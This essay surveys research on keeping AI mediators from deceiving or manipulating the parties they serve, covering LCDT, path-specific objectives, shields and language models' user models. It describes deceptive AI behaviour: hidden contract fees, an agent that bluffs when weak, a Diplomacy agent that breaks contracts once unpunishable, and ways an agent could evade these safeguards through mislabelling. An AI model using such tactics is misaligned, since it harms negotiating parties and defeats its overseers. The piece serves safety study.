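The agent is least useful when its score depends entirely on how people react. If the score is a person's approval, the agent ranks all answers equally, even when it can identify the right one, because it doesn't predict that its answer will change the person's rating. Shimi and Hubinger admit that it couldn't even ask someone to open a door. They would instead use the agent to imitate other decision-makers. For example, it could predict what a trusted human mediator would propose, because matching that proposal doesn't require influencing anyone. Its proposals could still be manipulative if the human mediator was.

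Joe Collman, a commenter on the post, points out that the agent can still change what a decision leads to. For example, it can swap the wires behind two buttons, which changes what each button does without influencing which one someone presses. A hidden fee works similarly. An LCDT planner working for A may expect B to sign without reading, with the same probability whatever the draft contains. If that probability is above one half, the planner still prefers the draft with the fee.

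Collman also doubts that the edited diagram always makes sense. An agent considering whether to burn someone's kite has to assume that the person would be just as likely to keep flying it afterwards. Similarly, a mediator might expect B to sign a contract that the mediator has just withdrawn.

Hubinger replies that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, but not necessarily one that behaves well. If the agent would do something harmful, it should do so during training, when developers can see and correct it. That could help with an agent like the Learned Deviator in Diplomacy, which kept its contracts until nobody could punish it. An LCDT agent with the same aim would break a contract as soon as doing so looked profitable, because it doesn't expect its partners to respond.

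These guarantees no longer hold if the labels in the diagram are wrong. An agent might represent a person as a mechanism with many parts, none of them labelled as a decision. For instance, a mediator could represent B as a reading speed, a level of tiredness and a response to flattery. It would then cut nothing and could deceive B freely. Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching the agent to apply the labels as people do, because people tend to see agents even where there are none.

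### Ignoring only some kinds of influence

An LCDT mediator ignores any effect its offer would have through B's decision, so it treats an offer B likes the same as one B hates. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes ignoring only the effects along paths that designers choose.

Part of the world is "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might qualify. When the agent scores an action, it replaces the delicate part with a value that the action can't affect. The replacement can be the part's present value, a forecast of how it would change naturally, or a prediction of its value under a trustworthy default policy.

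In one example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the person's position counts as delicate, the agent scores every plan as if the person will stay there. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for another reason, the agent takes the short path.

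A mediator's designers could treat B's preferences as delicate, but not B's answer to an offer. The mediator would then predict how B, with B's present preferences, would answer each proposal. For the angry B, the three planners give these scores:

| Option | Chance that B accepts | Ordinary planner | LCDT | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose (6, 4) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
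| Propose (5, 5) | 0.8 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Change B's preferences, then propose (6, 4) | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 1.6 |

The path-specific mediator proposes (5, 5). It can rely on B's dislike of unequal splits when choosing a deal, but it isn't rewarded for weakening that dislike.

The mediator could still exploit weaknesses that B already has. If it were scored on A's share, it could hide a fee in the contract because B skims contracts, though it would gain nothing by making B more careless. An operator could also restore the ordinary objective by putting B's real reactions back into the calculation.

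Removing an AI's reason to change someone's preferences doesn't guarantee that those preferences stay the same, either. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a service that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. Their method slowed the change in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some change. Bergen and Kraus's mediator seemed to entrench people by agreeing with them too often, which may have been a similar side effect.

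### When honest information changes minds

Suppose B refuses (6, 4) because B believes another buyer will pay 5, and the mediator knows that this buyer has gone bankrupt. If B's beliefs count as delicate, the mediator gets no credit for telling B the truth. If they don't, it would get as much credit for inventing a bankruptcy as for reporting a real one.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested this problem in two small games. In one, a player that is usually strong but sometimes weak tries to avoid an attack. Without restrictions, it learned to defend even when weak, so that its opponent would think it was strong. With a path-specific objective that ignored its influence on the opponent, it learned to be honest by retreating when weak.

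In the other game, a player knows a number and sends a report to someone who has to bet on the number. The player usually earns points when the bet is right, but sometimes earns more when it is wrong. The path-specific agent learned nothing because its report was its only way to affect its score. A mediator with information to share is in a similar position.

Sahbane and colleagues got better results from a "shield", a program that checks each new strategy for deception and keeps the last safe one if the new one fails. The agent then learned to report the number honestly. But the shield checked every possible situation, which is feasible for a game with three numbers but probably impossible for a conversation. It also needs a precise definition of deception, which Shimi and Hubinger had hoped to do without.

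A path-specific mediator could instead use a trustworthy default policy, for example by scoring each offer by how B would respond after a neutral adviser had explained all the evidence. The mediator would then gain nothing by lying or by choosing which facts to mention, because its score is calculated as if B already knew them all. It would also gain nothing by informing B, so the parties would still need a real adviser or a rule that requires full disclosure.

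That leaves preferences, which honest conversation also changes. A divorcing parent who starts out wanting revenge may later be glad that a mediator talked them out of it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* which version of a person an AI should serve when their preferences can change. In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at first but would want more of once he believed them. An AI that serves Bob's preferences at each moment will convert him, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial dislike. An AI that serves only his initial preferences won't convert him, but if he already believes the theories at the start, it will keep showing them to him.

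Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They also show that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematics. Designers therefore can't tell from a causal diagram which changes to allow. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what counts as delicate "a complicated ethical decision". *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks can't reliably separate helpful support and legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

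The parties may be better placed than the designers to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. A and B could agree beforehand that the mediator may correct factual errors and explain the terms, but not comment on how either of them ought to feel. They might regret that restriction if the talks failed because of a grudge. But people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, which gives Carroll and colleagues some hope that AI could too.

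### Garrabrant and Shah on the cost of avoiding human models

Two years after *Thoughts on Human Models*, Scott Garrabrant discussed its proposal with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Garrabrant thought it plausible that an AI could do advanced science without modelling people, that this would be enough to make the world much safer, and that such an AI would be easier to align. All three claims might well be false, but few researchers were working on the possibility.

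Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding AI models of people had changed since the original post. With enough work, overseers might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. But Garrabrant saw little hope that they could distinguish an AI that models people for legitimate purposes from one that is trying to manipulate them. A ban on all models of people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

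Shah agreed that an AI is harder to oversee when its task comes close to manipulation, but was more optimistic about human oversight and about AI learning what its developers intend. Shah guessed that the usual approach, in which AI learns from human feedback, was more than a hundred times as likely to work as building AI without models of people. Such an AI would have to discover how to reason instead of learning from humans, and it would be less useful because it would know less about what people want. It might also become more dangerous as it grew more capable, because if it ever had a reason to learn about people, it could do so quickly without having been trained to care about them.

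Garrabrant partly changed Shah's view that an AI's task determines how much it learns about people. Shah came to accept that feedback on the AI's reasoning, and not just on its results, also teaches it about people. Such feedback would make a large difference to an AI for physics, but very little to one for sales or marketing, which has to understand people anyway.

Mediation is much closer to sales than to physics. In a discussion that wasn't about mediators, Shah agreed that perhaps nobody should build AI for tasks so close to manipulation, and favoured steering AI towards science and engineering. For mediation, that could mean leaving angry disputes to people and using AI only to calculate good terms. Little would be lost in a dispute over money, but much more would be lost where the parties can't afford a human mediator or would have to wait months for one.

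### Mediators that have read human text

Even a mediator that only calculates terms needs something to turn the parties' statements into numbers. A language model is the obvious choice, but it has learned about people from nearly all of its training text. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) reports that models generally predict a person's beliefs better when given the person's demographic details and some earlier opinions. A party may reveal as much in a few messages, so withholding the party's file wouldn't stop the mediator from modeling that party.

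Language models also seem to model their users without being asked to. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked three small language models questions about the users in tens of thousands of conversations and adversarial prompts. They compressed each model's internal state into 128 numbers, which let a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation give similar answers. Editing these numbers in Llama-3.1-8B changed 78% of its answers about the targeted trait, compared with 13% for random edits. How readily the models helped with a harmful request also depended on what they inferred about the user's intentions.

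The edits matter because a trait that researchers can read from a model's internal state may just reflect the user's wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined a study that had predicted users' age, gender, education and social class from a model's internal state, and found that the wording of the conversations predicted them almost as well.

A designer might use such edits to give a mediator the same generic beliefs about everyone. But Holmov and colleagues' edits also changed 37% of the answers about untargeted traits, so the method isn't yet precise enough to hold one belief fixed without changing others.

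Removing the knowledge altogether may damage the mediator's grasp of language. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered the parameters that mattered most for reasoning about other people's beliefs in several language models, as little as 0.001% of the total. The models got worse at this reasoning, and most also got worse at a general test of language understanding. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 models and found that those better at reasoning about minds also tended to be better at understanding what people mean but don't say. It also found suggestive evidence that the two abilities share internal mechanisms. A mediator needs to understand implied meaning to recognize that "I suppose I could live with that" is a reluctant yes.

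Developers could try to keep this knowledge out of a model from the start. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training data, almost word by word. For their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine as much as cutting computing power 7,000-fold would have. Medicine is a fairly separate subject, however, whereas information about people appears throughout novels, emails and court records. Filtering out manuals on persuasion might be feasible, but a model could still learn a good deal about persuasion from novels.

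A general-purpose language model therefore seems unable to meet the behaviorist genie's conditions. LCDT doesn't fit such a model well either, because the model has no causal diagram that labels people's decisions, and its knowledge of a person may be spread across many parts of the network.

Path-specific objectives are more promising because developers can apply them during training. Developers could simulate two copies of each party, let the mediator talk to one, and give the other only a neutral explanation of the terms. If the reward depended on whether the second copy accepted the deal, the mediator would earn no reward for learning to persuade the first. It would still retain whatever it had already learned about persuasion from human text.
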